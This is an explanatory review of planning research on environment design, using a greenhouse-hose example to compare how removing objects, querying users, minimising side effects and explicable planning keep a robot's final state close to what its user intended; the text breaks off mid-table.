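# Environment Design to Prevent Mismatches Between the Goal State a User Intends and the One a Robot Reaches

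## How a robot can meet its stated goal and still end in the wrong state

Environment design means changing the surroundings of an agent (a person, program or robot), rather than the agent itself, to change what it does. A recent branch of the field deals with robots that achieve the goal a person gave them but leave the world in a state the person never wanted. The usual remedy is to change the surroundings physically before the task starts, by removing, moving or covering an object or blocking the path to it, so that the robot doesn't end up in that state.

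The standard example is a greenhouse fire. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps. The user pictures a watering pail. The robot picks up a nearby hose, which the user did not know it could use, and sprays everything, including the lamps. The sudden temperature change shatters the lamps, sparks fall on the plants, and the greenhouse burns. Sikes's (2025) master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, tells the story at more length, and Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) published the peer-reviewed version of the research under the same title.

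The example is invented, and Sikes admits that it is extreme. It is useful because nothing in it malfunctions. The plants got water, and the robot carried out the request in the easiest way it could.

### The greenhouse as a planning problem

To describe exactly what went wrong, we need some terms from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. A *fluent* is a yes-or-no fact about the world, and a *state* is the set of fluents that are true. A toy greenhouse example has six fluents: the plants are watered, the robot holds the pail, the robot holds the hose, the hose is in the greenhouse, the lamps have covers, and there is a fire. These give 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states. At the start, the only true fluent is that the hose is in the greenhouse.

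An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true (add effects) and the fluents it makes false (delete effects). Performing action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

The toy robot has one hand, so it can hold only one tool at a time. "Take the hose" requires a hose in the greenhouse, and it makes "holds the hose" true and "holds the pail" false. "Take the pail" has no precondition, and it makes "holds the pail" true and "holds the hose" false. "Pour" requires the pail in hand and makes "watered" true. "Spray" has two versions, one for bare lamps and one for covered lamps. Both make "watered" true, but the version for bare lamps also makes "fire" true.

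Each action also has a *cost*, which might stand for time or energy. Suppose fetching the pail costs 4, fetching the hose costs 2, and watering with either costs 1. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. An *optimal* plan is one with the lowest cost. The pail plan costs 5 and the hose plan costs 3, so a robot that minimises cost takes the hose.

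The distinction on which everything else rests is the one between a goal specification and a goal state. The *goal specification* is the handful of fluents the user asks for, in this case the single fluent "the plants are watered". A *goal state* is a complete state in which those fluents are true, with all the others settled one way or the other. Since the request fixes one fluent out of six, 2⁵ = 32 of the conceivable states satisfy it. Most of them are impossible in practice, because no sequence of actions leads there. Four are possible: the robot ends with the pail or with the hose in its hand, and there is or is not a fire. (A plan may contain pointless steps, so the robot can spray with the hose, start the fire and then pick up the pail.)

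The user's request was sensible given what the user believed. The *user model* is the initial state, actions and costs that the user takes the robot to have. In this model, no action involves a hose, and the only way to water the plants ends with the pail in hand and no fire. The robot plans with the *robot model*, which also includes actions that use the hose. The user had no reason to rule out a fire in the request, because nothing in the user model could lead to one.

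Some of the research uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The model also includes a *reward*, a number that scores how good a state or action is for the agent. Instead of a plan, the agent has a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

### When a design succeeds

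A goal specification admits many final states, and the user intends only some of them. A design, meaning a set of modifications to the environment, succeeds when every state that the robot can reach and that satisfies the specification is an intended one. In symbols, let $\Pi$ be the set of the robot's plans after the modifications, $T(I,\pi)$ the state in which plan $\pi$ ends when it starts from the initial state $I$, and $S_U$ the set of states the user intends. The design succeeds when

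$$T(I,\pi) \in S_U \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

This condition is too easy to meet on its own. If the designer removes both the pail and the hose, the robot has no plan and so cannot reach an unintended goal state. But it also cannot water the plants, and they die. A usable design must therefore also leave the robot at least one plan.

Sikes and her co-authors consider moving the hose, covering the lamps and removing the hose. If moving the hose to the far end of the toy greenhouse raises the cost of fetching it from 2 to 6, these changes have the following results.

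| Modification | Goal states the robot can reach | Of these, with a fire | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Hose, cost 3 |
| Hose moved to the far end | 4 | 2 | Pail, cost 5 |
| Covers on the lamps | 2 | 0 | Hose, cost 3 |
| Hose removed | 1 | 0 | Pail, cost 5 |

Moving the hose makes the robot less likely to use it, because the hose plan now costs 7 and a cost-minimising robot will prefer the pail. But the robot can still reach both fiery states. Sikes and colleagues point out that wherever the hose is put, there is some plan in which the robot fetches it and sprays the plants.

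Whether that matters depends on how one reads "can reach". Sikes and colleagues build their basic definitions on the cautious reading, which counts every plan. They concede that this includes plans nobody would expect and may require larger changes than the situation needs. Sikes gives the example of a robot that makes ten circles before it waters the flowers. If only optimal plans count, moving the hose is enough, but the design then works only if the robot reliably chooses an optimal plan and the optimal plans stay the same. If a colleague borrows the pail for an afternoon, using the hose becomes the optimal way to water the plants again.

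With the lamps covered, the robot still takes the hose because using it still takes the least effort, but the plan no longer ends in a fire. Sikes holds that moving the tools and covering the lamps would together probably avert the disaster without guaranteeing it, because as long as a hose is in the greenhouse, at least one plan will involve it. That is a good argument against moving the hose, but it works against the covers only if the user objects to the hose itself. If the user minds only the fire, and the covers stay on and keep the water out, the design succeeds because every reachable goal state in the toy model is one the user intends.

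The toy model has no fluent for a flooded aisle or for covers that leak. A real hose might cause trouble that the six fluents do not capture, and a check over all plans can only catch differences that the chosen fluents express. The check can also miss things that happen along the way, because the condition concerns final states. A robot that sprays half the greenhouse and then mops it dry would pass. Sikes and colleagues answer that one can add fluents to track intermediate states, such as one that becomes true when the robot first uses the hose and stays true afterward. This works if someone anticipates which intermediate events need tracking.

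Of these changes, only removing the hose (or, equivalently, locking it out of the robot's reach) satisfies the condition for a user who wants neither fire nor hose. The robot still has the hose actions, but their precondition never holds. Only one goal state remains, and it matches what the user expects, except that the hose is missing.

Users do not normally list the states they intend. Sikes and colleagues use the state the user expected as a stand-in, and define goal state divergence as the number of fluents that differ between that state and the robot's final state.

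### Who could have prevented the fire, and by changing what

Removing the hose is environment design because it changes the world. A designer could instead have changed the robot, by deleting its hose skill, or its objective, by adding "no fire" to the goal. A third option was to change the user's beliefs by explaining beforehand that this robot uses hoses, and the user would then presumably have worded the request more carefully.

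This approach adds a third party to the user, who states the goal, and the robot, which pursues it. Sikes calls this third party the *designer*, an outside agent who modifies the environment offline, before the user and the robot become active in it. As a result, the robot doesn't have to question the user or reason about the user's beliefs, and neither of them has to rearrange the room.

The designer needs knowledge that the user lacks, though in a small greenhouse the same person might fill both roles on different days. The user in the story did not know that the robot could use a hose and so had no reason to lock the hose away. The designer must know both what the robot can do and what the user thinks it can do. Sikes therefore assumes that both models are available and that the robot works in a structured setting, where one can trace a bad outcome to the object that made it possible.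 Even then, she presents the modifications as more of a fail-safe than a complete preventive measure, because choosing them requires predicting how the user and robot will behave.

### Where environment design comes from

Robots hardly appear in the first papers on the subject. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) used the examples of a teacher who hands out gold stars for correctly solved problems and parents who allow more television to a child who comes home after school. In each case an interested party cares how an agent behaves, cannot dictate the behaviour, and can give only limited rewards. They modelled the agent with a Markov decision process. The interested party adds a reward $\Delta(s)$ to each state $s$, and the agent then follows the policy that is best for its own reward plus $\Delta$. The added rewards may not be negative,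 so the interested party cannot punish the agent, and their expected total may not exceed a fixed limit.

Finding the rewards that lead to the most valuable policy within the budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The interested party also usually does not know the agent's reward function. Zhang and Parkes propose guessing that function, offering the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observing what the agent does. If the agent does not behave as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the observed behaviour also rules out other candidate reward functions.

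An interested party might alter more than incentives. In the workshop paper *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes wrote that environment design also includes changing the available actions, changing the probabilities of their outcomes and "landscaping" the physical space. They warned that such changes are likely to be costly and may have unexpected or undesirable consequences.

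A year later, Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009) stated the problem in general form in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. They take an agent with a fixed way of making decisions and look for the permitted change to its environment that brings those decisions closest to what the interested party wants. They contrast this with most AI research, in which the agent is designed and the environment is taken as given. They note that placing obstacles or changing the lighting can alter a robot's plans, and that a robot's hardware may limit what reprogramming it could achieve. In their formulation, when several decisions are equally good for the agent, the designer should assume it will choose the one that is worst for the designer. In the greenhouse, moving the hose just far enough to make the two plans equally good for the robot therefore achieves nothing.

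In planning, the idea first served a different purpose. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) asks how to change an environment so that an observer can tell as early as possible which goal an agent is pursuing. Its example is a simplified airport grid with one entrance and two boarding gates, one domestic and one international. A passenger on a shortest path can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, and until the turn an observer cannot know which gate it will be. The paper defines worst case distinctiveness as the length of the longest opening stretch that optimal paths to two different goals share, which is 4 here. One well-placed barrier, which rules out a single action, reduces it to 0, so passengers reveal their gate with the first step. Neither gate becomes farther away, because the method only accepts changes that preserve the length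 of the shortest path to every goal.

The first version of goal recognition design assumed agents that always act optimally, actions with certain outcomes and an observer who sees everything. Keren and Yeoh's conference tutorial, *Goal Recognition Design* (2019), presented later versions that allow for somewhat suboptimal agents, chance outcomes and observers with imperfect sensors. Other work changed the objective. Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) redesigned environments with uncertain outcomes so that the agent itself performs better, and tested this on benchmarks that included a vacuum cleaning robot. In *Learning to Design Games* (2018), an algorithm learns to generate mazes meant to challenge the agents inside them.

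In the greenhouse, the robot adopts the goal the user stated, and Sikes and colleagues build this into their definitions by giving the robot model and the user model the same goal specification. The final state can still be unintended because the specification leaves some fluents open. Policy teaching addresses a different problem, in which the teacher and the student want different things. It steers the agent's behaviour as a whole, whereas in the greenhouse the route to an intended final state does not matter unless someone has added fluents to record it. In goal recognition design, the observer does not know what the agent wants. The method is not concerned with the fluents a goal leaves open, so an airport barrier that makes passengers' first step reveal their gate succeeds whatever condition they leave the gate in.

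The methods are much the same, however. Moving the hose makes one course of action more attractive than another while leaving both open, as the gold stars do. Removing it takes an action away, as the airport barrier does. But the airport barrier had to leave every shortest path as short as it was, and removing the hose would not meet that requirement because it raises the cost of watering the plants from 3 to 5. The design problem that Sikes and colleagues set doesn't limit how much a modification can raise the robot's costs. It minimises the cost of the modifications themselves, so a designer who wants the plants watered quickly as well as safely has to specify that separately.

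## Deciding whether to change the world, the robot or the user's beliefs

Removing the hose saves the greenhouse, but in theory four other approaches could save it with the hose left in place. The robot could ask the user a question before it starts, look for a way of watering the plants that disturbs little else, or do what the user expects, even if that takes longer. Or someone could tell the user about the hose. Planning researchers have developed versions of all four, which differ mainly in how much the robot, or whoever informs the user, has to know.

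### Asking the user

Asking a general question such as "Are you sure you only want the plants watered?" doesn't help much. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that such questions are bound to fail because users leave things out when they cannot imagine the task going any other way. For example, someone who asks for a cup of tea doesn't add that it should contain water, but could easily say whether they would mind tea made without it. The robot should therefore ask about particular fluents, though picking the right ones is difficult.

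In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the user gives the robot a goal and a plan that the user believes would achieve it. The robot may be unable to carry out this plan (in the tea example, the user tells the robot to fetch the good leaves with a ladder, but it cannot climb ladders). It can still run the plan through the user model and note which fluents are true at the end. If the plan would have given the user what they wanted, those fluents include everything they want. If the robot can reach a state in which all of these fluents are true, it does so without asking the user anything. Otherwise, it asks about the fluents one at a time until it either has a plan that covers everything the user might still want or learns that the user wants something it cannot deliver.

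To choose the order of its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fluent $f$ is to belong to the user's true goal $G^*$:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|}.$$

Here $C(\pi_H)$ is the cost of the plan the user supplied, $C(\hat\pi_f)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in the user model that achieves both the stated goal and $f$, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the user picks low-cost plans. Fetching a ladder is a lot of effort for ordinary tea but would make sense for good leaves, so the robot treats good leaves as a likely part of the goal. It combines this estimate with an estimate of how far the answer would settle whether it can satisfy the user at all.

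In the greenhouse, the user's plan would be to take the pail and pour, which ends with the plants watered, the pail in the robot's hand and the hose still in the greenhouse. Since the method looks only at fluents that are true, the absence of a fire counts only if someone adds a fluent for "no fire", which Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for. The robot can match all of this by using the pail, so it waters the plants without starting a fire or asking the user anything. If a colleague has borrowed the pail, the robot has to ask the user. If the user doesn't care about the pail but does care about avoiding a fire, the robot has no acceptable plan, so it correctly reports this and leaves the plants unwatered.

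Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from five standard planning domains. They deleted one fluent at random from each goal and made the user model by removing preconditions and delete effects from the robot model. They took the answers to the robot's questions from the original goal, so no people took part. In 13 of the 25 problems the robot needed no questions. In the worst case it asked an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would put up with. In Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, the method saved very few questions. In one problem, for example, the robot asked 6.4 instead of 7.

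Users may not want to write out a plan either. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from a reward function instead. The robot works out which policies would be optimal for that reward in the user model. It lists the states that none of these policies visit, which the user may want it to avoid, and the states that all of them visit, which the user may want it to reach. The robot then looks in its own model for a policy that respects both lists in full, and asks about the states where it finds a conflict. A burning greenhouse goes on the list of states to avoid because nothing in the user model leads to one, so the robot again takes the pail and doesn't need to ask.

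One of their tests closely resembles the hose story. A robot crossing a grid can use a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. The robot asked an average of 2.2 questions on a 4×4 grid and 14.25 on an 11×11 grid. For comparison, they ran a simplified version of inverse reward design, an older method that infers the reward the user meant and never asks questions. Across all their test grids, this simplified version violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. The querying method is guaranteed to violate none, but only if the user model is right, and in the experiments the robot was given that model ready-made.

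*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. The robot needs only a set of models that the user might have in mind. In each model it looks for *bottleneck states*, the states through which every route to the goal must pass. Users have no reason to mention these. A visitor who believes that the only way to a museum is by ferry won't say that they also want to see the port. The robot therefore treats the bottlenecks from all the models as possible unstated subgoals. It visits the ones it can and asks first about those it cannot reach. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking in this order never increases the expected number of questions.

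For the greenhouse user, every route passes through a state in which the robot holds the pail and ends in a state with no fire. The robot can reach both states, so this method doesn't bother the user either.

On three of four kinds of 8×8 grid, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. On the fourth, a layout of connected rooms, both averaged 3.2. The robot took more than five minutes per grid to work out what to ask. Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single well-chosen question, and asked which they would buy. Of the 54, 37 chose the robot that asked one question. The preference was clear in a tour-guide scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions. It was not statistically significant in an office scenario, where the other robot asked five, which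 suggests that people don't much mind a few unnecessary questions.

All three methods assume that users answer truthfully and correctly. In Tulli and colleagues' study, participants chose the answer that matched the optimal plan 68.1% of the time. This result doesn't quite test the assumption, but it gives little support for it.

### Disturbing as little as possible

A robot with no user model and nobody to ask can still limit its side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan makes that is not specified in the goal, whether or not anybody minds it. The paper's simplest method uses an ordinary cost-minimising planner to find the plan that changes the fewest fluents. After the robot reaches its goal, the plan must check each remaining fluent, at a cost of 0 if the fluent has its original value and 1 if it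 does not. The complete plan with the lowest cost is therefore the one with the fewest side effects.

This also saves the greenhouse, but only just. The pail plan has one side effect, the pail in the robot's hand, while the hose plan has two, the hose in the robot's hand and the fire, so the robot takes the pail. If we delete "fire" from the list of fluents, each plan has one side effect and the planner could choose either. Even with "fire" on the list, burning down the greenhouse counts exactly as much as holding a hose unless someone gives it more weight.

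Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure side effects by the harm they do to others. One method minimises the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach after the robot has finished. A stricter one minimises the number of their existing plans that stop working. In one test problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon, which have three possible goals between them, cannot cross the oil. The truck can clean up at most three squares. If it drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. The plan that changes the fewest fluents reduces the side effects from 17 to 13 but still blocks all three goals, while the plan that protects the animals' goals blocks only one.

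In five of the twelve test problems, the ordinary plan blocked at least one goal of another agent. Protecting goals reduced the number of blocked goals to zero in all of these except the truck problem. Minimizing the number of changed fluents protects goals less reliably. On one problem, the most conservative plan had two side effects instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Avoiding side effects also took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. For the truck problem, protecting goals took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

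These methods don't need a model of the user, but they do need a list of other agents' possible goals, which Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand. They also need fluents detailed enough to represent the damage, because a robot will not plan around oil, for example, if none of its fluents represent it.

### Correcting the user's beliefs, or living up to them

The most direct fix is to tell the user about the hose beforehand. Planning researchers call this *model reconciliation*. The robot compares its own model with the user model and tells the user about the differences that matter.

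Sometimes a user can state the objective correctly only after their beliefs are corrected. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has confused the two. If the reward is for pressing a switch, any reward that looks right to the supervisor will lead the robot to the unsafe state, and the supervisor will think any reward that works is wrong. Rewarding the safe state itself would avoid the problem, and telling the supervisor which switch is which would solve it.

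Choosing what to explain is hard because a robot may differ from the user's picture of it in many ways, and the difference that causes serious harm may look minor beforehand. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, observe that model reconciliation was not specifically aimed at discovering side effects. They write that one could imagine a version that chooses its explanations with side effects in mind, but that existing techniques do not do this by themselves. Their position paper has no experiments, so the case for using explanation to avoid unwanted goal states rests on argument alone.

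The robot can also leave the user's beliefs as they are and act on them. This is *explicable planning*, in which the robot picks the plan that comes closest to what a person would expect. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, measure the *inexplicability* of a robot's plan by its distance from the nearest expected plan. In their experiments the expected plans are the optimal ones in the user model, and the distance is

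$$e^{|c_H(\pi) - c_H^*|},$$

where $c_H(\pi)$ is the cost of the robot's plan in the user model and $c_H^*$ is the cost of an optimal plan there. If the plan is impossible in the user model, the distance is infinite. The hose plan is impossible in the greenhouse user's model, so the robot takes the pail, at a cost of 5 instead of 3.

Explicable planning is stricter than necessary for the greenhouse. If the lamps have covers, using the hose is harmless, yet the robot must still fetch the pail because the user does not expect a hose. Sikes and colleagues point out that explicable planning tries to match the whole plan and not only the final state. It can also be impossible, because there may be no plan that works in both the user model and the robot model. This happens in the greenhouse when the pail is out on loan.

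### Paying once or paying every time

Even when the robot can do what people expect, doing so may take extra effort every time it repeats the task, whereas changing the world usually takes effort only once. Kulkarni and colleagues study this trade-off with a restaurant in which a robot carries orders from the kitchen to two booths. The customers expect it to go directly between two tables, but it cannot pass there, so it takes a longer route that they find odd. Explicable planning cannot help in this case because the robot cannot follow the route they expect.

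The designer can put up two barriers so that customers see that the way is closed and expect the detour. The robot still drives as it did before. The barriers change the world in order to change people's beliefs, and they replace an explanation that, as Kulkarni and colleagues note, a robot serving different people would otherwise have to keep repeating.

Whether the barriers are worth it depends on how often the robot makes the trip. Kulkarni and colleagues look for the set of modifications $\xi$ that minimises

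$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\,IE(\xi) \;+\; \beta\,C(\xi) \;+\; \kappa\,T\,c_R(\xi).$$

$T$ is the number of repetitions. $IE(\xi)$ is the lowest inexplicability the robot can achieve after the modifications, $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the modifications, and $c_R(\xi)$ is the cost of the robot's plan. If there are several tasks, $IE$ and $c_R$ are averages over them. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ express how much the designer cares about each term.

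The three terms change differently as $T$ increases. The modification term stays constant because the designer makes the modifications only once. The last term grows in proportion to $T$ because the robot carries out its plan every time. The first term grows more and more slowly because people get used to odd behaviour, so each repetition counts for only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten repetitions count as much as about 6.5 first occurrences, and no number of repetitions counts for more than 10.

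In the simulated restaurant, the designer could place barriers at any of six passages, which gives 64 possible designs. Kulkarni and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 30$, $\kappa = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The algorithm chose no barriers for a single trip, whether the robot served one booth or either of the two, but chose the two barriers for ten repetitions. If each barrier has a cost of 1, the pair adds 60 to the total. The pair would lower the total for a single trip only if it reduced inexplicability by more than 60, whereas over ten trips a reduction of about 9.2 per trip is enough.

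Kulkarni and colleagues then generated 20 design problems in each of three standard planning domains, with three tasks per problem. People wrongly assume that the robot can pick up several blocks at once in Blocksworld, move diagonally in IPC-Grid, and load a truck wherever the driver is in Driverlog, a delivery domain. The figures before each arrow are for explicable planning alone, and those after it are the results with modifications.

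| Domain | Repetitions | Inexplicability | Cost of robot's plan | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 | 14.11 → 2.18 | 8.69 → 9.52 | 16.28 → 4.87 |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 91.90 → 14.20 | 8.69 → 9.52 | 113.63 → 38.33 |
| IPC-Grid | 10 | 23,264 → 9,479 | 24.84 → 24.84 | 23,326 → 9,542 |
| Driverlog | 1 | 2.26 → 1.60 | 8.46 → 9.17 | 4.37 → 4.09 |
| Driverlog | 10 | 14.70 → 8.93 | 8.45 → 9.71 | 35.85 → 33.50 |

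The modifications always helped, but I would not read much into the percentages, and neither should anyone planning a restaurant.

The distance measure is exponential, so a plan three steps longer than expected scores about 20 and one ten steps longer scores about 22,000. A few bad cases can therefore dominate an average, as the figures for IPC-Grid suggest. Some of the modifications in these domains are new rules for the robot rather than physical changes, and Kulkarni and colleagues say that in practice a modification may consist of telling people that, for instance, the robot cannot move diagonally at certain places. All the tests were run in simulation, and nobody measured how odd real people found the robot.

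Driverlog gives the most useful result for a designer. The modifications there make the robot's plans longer, because the driver has to get out of the truck before anyone loads or unloads it. When Kulkarni and colleagues varied the number of repetitions from 1 to 50 on one Driverlog problem, the algorithm found modifications worth making for a single repetition but none for 50, whichever of four weights they gave to inexplicability.

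The averages in the table show why. The modifications reduce inexplicability by 5.77 points over ten repetitions, including about 0.89 in the first. The reduction shrinks as people get used to the robot, so its sum can never exceed ten times the first value, about 8.9. The robot's plan costs 1.26 more each time, which adds 0.315 to the weighted total per repetition, or almost 16 after 50 repetitions. On these averages, the modifications stop being worthwhile after about 25 repetitions. So repetition favours a modification only if it doesn't add a cost every time.

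### How long the hose takes to pay for itself

The same reasoning applies to the greenhouse, using minutes as the measure. Suppose the robot has no user model, so it asks before every watering whether it may use the hose, and the user spends 30 seconds answering. Removing the hose takes 10 minutes and makes the question unnecessary, so the time saved equals the time spent after 20 waterings.

But the hose was there for a reason. Suppose one task in ten takes 5 minutes longer without it, perhaps because the far beds need more water than a pail holds. That is an average of 30 seconds per task, exactly what the designer saved on the question. The 10 minutes never come back, however long the robot works there. In general, if the removal takes $D$, the question takes $q$, and a fraction $p$ of tasks take $d$ longer, the change pays for itself after

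$$n = \frac{D}{q - p\,d}$$

tasks, provided that $q$ is greater than $p\,d$. If only one task in twenty needs the extra 5 minutes, the answer is 40 tasks.

The formula also assumes that nobody brings the hose back. If a gardener returns it every week and the robot waters once a day, the designer spends 10 minutes a week removing it to save three and a half minutes.

Asking and removing may not be equally safe, a difference the calculation so far leaves out. Someone who answers the same question every day will eventually say yes without thinking. Suppose this happens once in a thousand waterings and the resulting fire causes a loss equal to 100 hours of work. The expected loss is 6 minutes per watering, twelve times as long as the question takes. Removal now saves more time than it takes by the second watering, even in the case where it previously never did. If the accident is serious enough,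 the time spent on questions hardly matters, and the decision depends on how often each safeguard fails.

### When the robot cannot do the work

Asking questions, avoiding side effects and explicable planning all require changing how the robot plans, which the owner of a finished product may be unable to do. Explanation and rearranging the environment remain possible. Kulkarni and colleagues briefly consider a robot that always follows an optimal plan and never deviates from it to meet expectations. The designer then chooses modifications that make the most surprising of the robot's optimal plans less surprising. Locking a cupboard, for example, works on such a robot because it doesn't require changing how the robot plans.

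Changing the world also has an advantage when the robot's state representation lacks the relevant facts. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes incomplete models as inevitable in practice. If the greenhouse robot has no fluent for fire, it cannot ask about fire or count it as a side effect. Even with the fluent, it may not know that fire matters to the user. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Removing the hose works in both cases, provided the designer has thought about water and hot lamps.

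In other cases the robot can predict the damage but can't avoid it. The oil-leaking truck has a good model and a planner that protects the animals' goals, but even its best plan blocks one of them. More careful planning won't unblock that goal, though a different layout or a truck that doesn't leak might.

All this is easier in a structured setting where the same tasks recur, such as a warehouse or a restaurant kitchen. The designer can foresee what the robot will do and spread the effort of a change over many repetitions. The user model is also easier to obtain. Sikes and colleagues suggest that one model may serve for several tasks, and for several users who share the same beliefs. Sometimes the designer can guess the model, because people who worked with an earlier version of the robot, for example, will probably expect the new one to have the same abilities.

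A public park offers few of these advantages. Visitors bring their own belongings, and a designer who clears the paths in the morning cannot count on finding them clear at noon. If the robot will do a job only once, asking the user a question is nearly always easier than rebuilding anything. If the robot has many different jobs, there may be no set of modifications that suits them all. For that case, Kulkarni and colleagues propose modifying the environment for some tasks and letting the robot adapt its behaviour for the rest.

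Modifications can also harm the people who share the space. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case of a robot in a cage, which is perfectly predictable but never achieves anything. More often, a modification stops other people from doing something. Klassen and colleagues count the goals that others can no longer reach because of a robot's actions, and this measure works equally well for a designer's modifications. Shutting the hose in a cupboard could take away a goal from a gardener who needs it to fill the pond, and from anyone who would have used it to put out a small fire. A cupboard that they can open but the robot cannot would keep the hose from the robot and leave them their goals.

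## Measuring how far the outcome can differ from what the user expects

A locked cupboard, a longer walk to the hose and a set of lamp covers all make the greenhouse safer, though not equally safe. To compare them, a designer needs to measure how far the robot's final state can be from the one the user had in mind. Sikes and colleagues start with any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their *state divergence* is the symmetric difference, which is the set of fluents that are true in one state but not in the other:

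$$SD(s_1,s_2) = s_1 \,\Delta\, s_2 = (s_1 \setminus s_2)\cup(s_2\setminus s_1).$$

Suppose the user expects the robot to water the plants with the pail, but it uses the hose without wetting anything else. The divergence is then {pail used, hose used}. The set excludes "watered", which is true in both states, and "fire", which is false in both.

*Goal state divergence* is the state divergence between the final states of two plans. If the user expects plan $\pi_H$ and the robot carries out plan $\pi_R$, it is

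$$GSD(\pi_H,\pi_R) = SD\big(T_H(I_H,\pi_H),\; T_R(I_R,\pi_R)\big),$$

where $T_H$ and $I_H$ are the transition function and initial state of the user model, and $T_R$ and $I_R$ are those of the robot model. Since each plan runs in its own model, the user's plan need not be possible in reality. A user who wrongly believes that the robot can climb ladders still expects a particular final state, and the designer can compare the real one with it. The two models must, however, have the same goal specification and the same list of fluents.

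### Two bounds instead of one number

The designer rarely knows $\pi_H$. The user states a goal but not a plan, and many plans may achieve the goal. The robot may also have several plans to choose from. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and the smallest divergence over all pairs of plans:

$$GD^{\uparrow} = \max_{\pi_H\in\Pi_H,\;\pi_R\in\Pi_R} |GSD(\pi_H,\pi_R)|, \qquad GD^{\downarrow} = \min_{\pi_H\in\Pi_H,\;\pi_R\in\Pi_R} |GSD(\pi_H,\pi_R)|.$$

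Here $\Pi_H$ contains every plan that works in the user model, $\Pi_R$ contains every plan that works in the robot model, and the vertical bars stand for the number of fluents in a set. A planner can find both bounds by planning for the user and the robot together and then comparing the two final states fluent by fluent.

Sikes and colleagues state two propositions, that the true divergence is never larger than $GD^{\uparrow}$ and that it is never smaller than $GD^{\downarrow}$. The proof is that the plan the user expects and the plan the robot carries out are one of the pairs considered, so their divergence must lie between the maximum and the minimum. The propositions don't apply if the user expects something the user model doesn't allow, or the robot does something the robot model doesn't allow, because the real pair is then not among those considered.

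An upper bound of 0 is the best possible result, because the robot's final state will then match the user's expectation whichever plans the robot and the user choose. A lower bound of 0 means only that at least one robot plan ends in a state the user might expect, and the robot may choose a different plan. If the lower bound is above 0, the robot will surprise the user whichever plan it chooses, so more careful planning cannot prevent the mismatch.

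The width of the gap between the bounds shows how uncertain the designer still is. In her thesis, Sikes goes further and writes

$$GSD \approx GD^{\uparrow} - GD^{\downarrow}.$$

The gap between the bounds cannot itself be an estimate of how many fluents differ. If both bounds are 5, the gap is 0, but exactly five fluents differ. Sikes also compares the gap to a confidence interval and explains that a smaller gap means a more confident estimate. This holds if the estimate is the range from $GD^{\downarrow}$ to $GD^{\uparrow}$, not the difference between them. However, the range isn't a statistical confidence interval, because no probability is involved. If the models are right, the true number always lies within the range.

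An upper bound of 0 can also be hard to reach even when the user model and the robot model are identical. Suppose the robot may leave the pail either on its shelf or on the floor. The user might expect the shelf while the robot chooses the floor, so the upper bound is at least 1. More generally, if the user could expect two final states that differ in $k$ fluents, the upper bound is at least $k/2$, because any state the robot reaches must differ from one of them in at least $k/2$ fluents. Locking things away from the robot doesn't reduce this part of the divergence. The user has to ask for something more specific, such as having the pail back on its shelf. Sikes and colleagues similarly had to rewrite the goals in their own tests so that every plan ended in the same state.

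Worst case distinctiveness, the measure from the airport example, and $GD^{\uparrow}$ both measure the worst case, but the former concerns the beginning of a plan and the latter only the end.

### The greenhouse in numbers

To calculate the bounds for the greenhouse, we can use a slightly different set of six fluents: watered, pail used, hose used, lamp wet, lamp broken and fire. The two "used" fluents become true when the robot waters plants with that tool, and they stay true. The pail plan costs 4 and the hose plan costs 2. These figures include only the cost of fetching the tools, since watering costs the same with either.

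The user knows only about the pail, so expects the final state {watered, pail used}. The robot can end in five states, depending on its tools and the lamps.

| How the robot waters the plants | Fluents true at the end | Number that differ from the user's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pail only | Watered, pail used | 0 |
| Hose only, bare lamps | Watered, hose used, lamp wet, lamp broken, fire | 5 |
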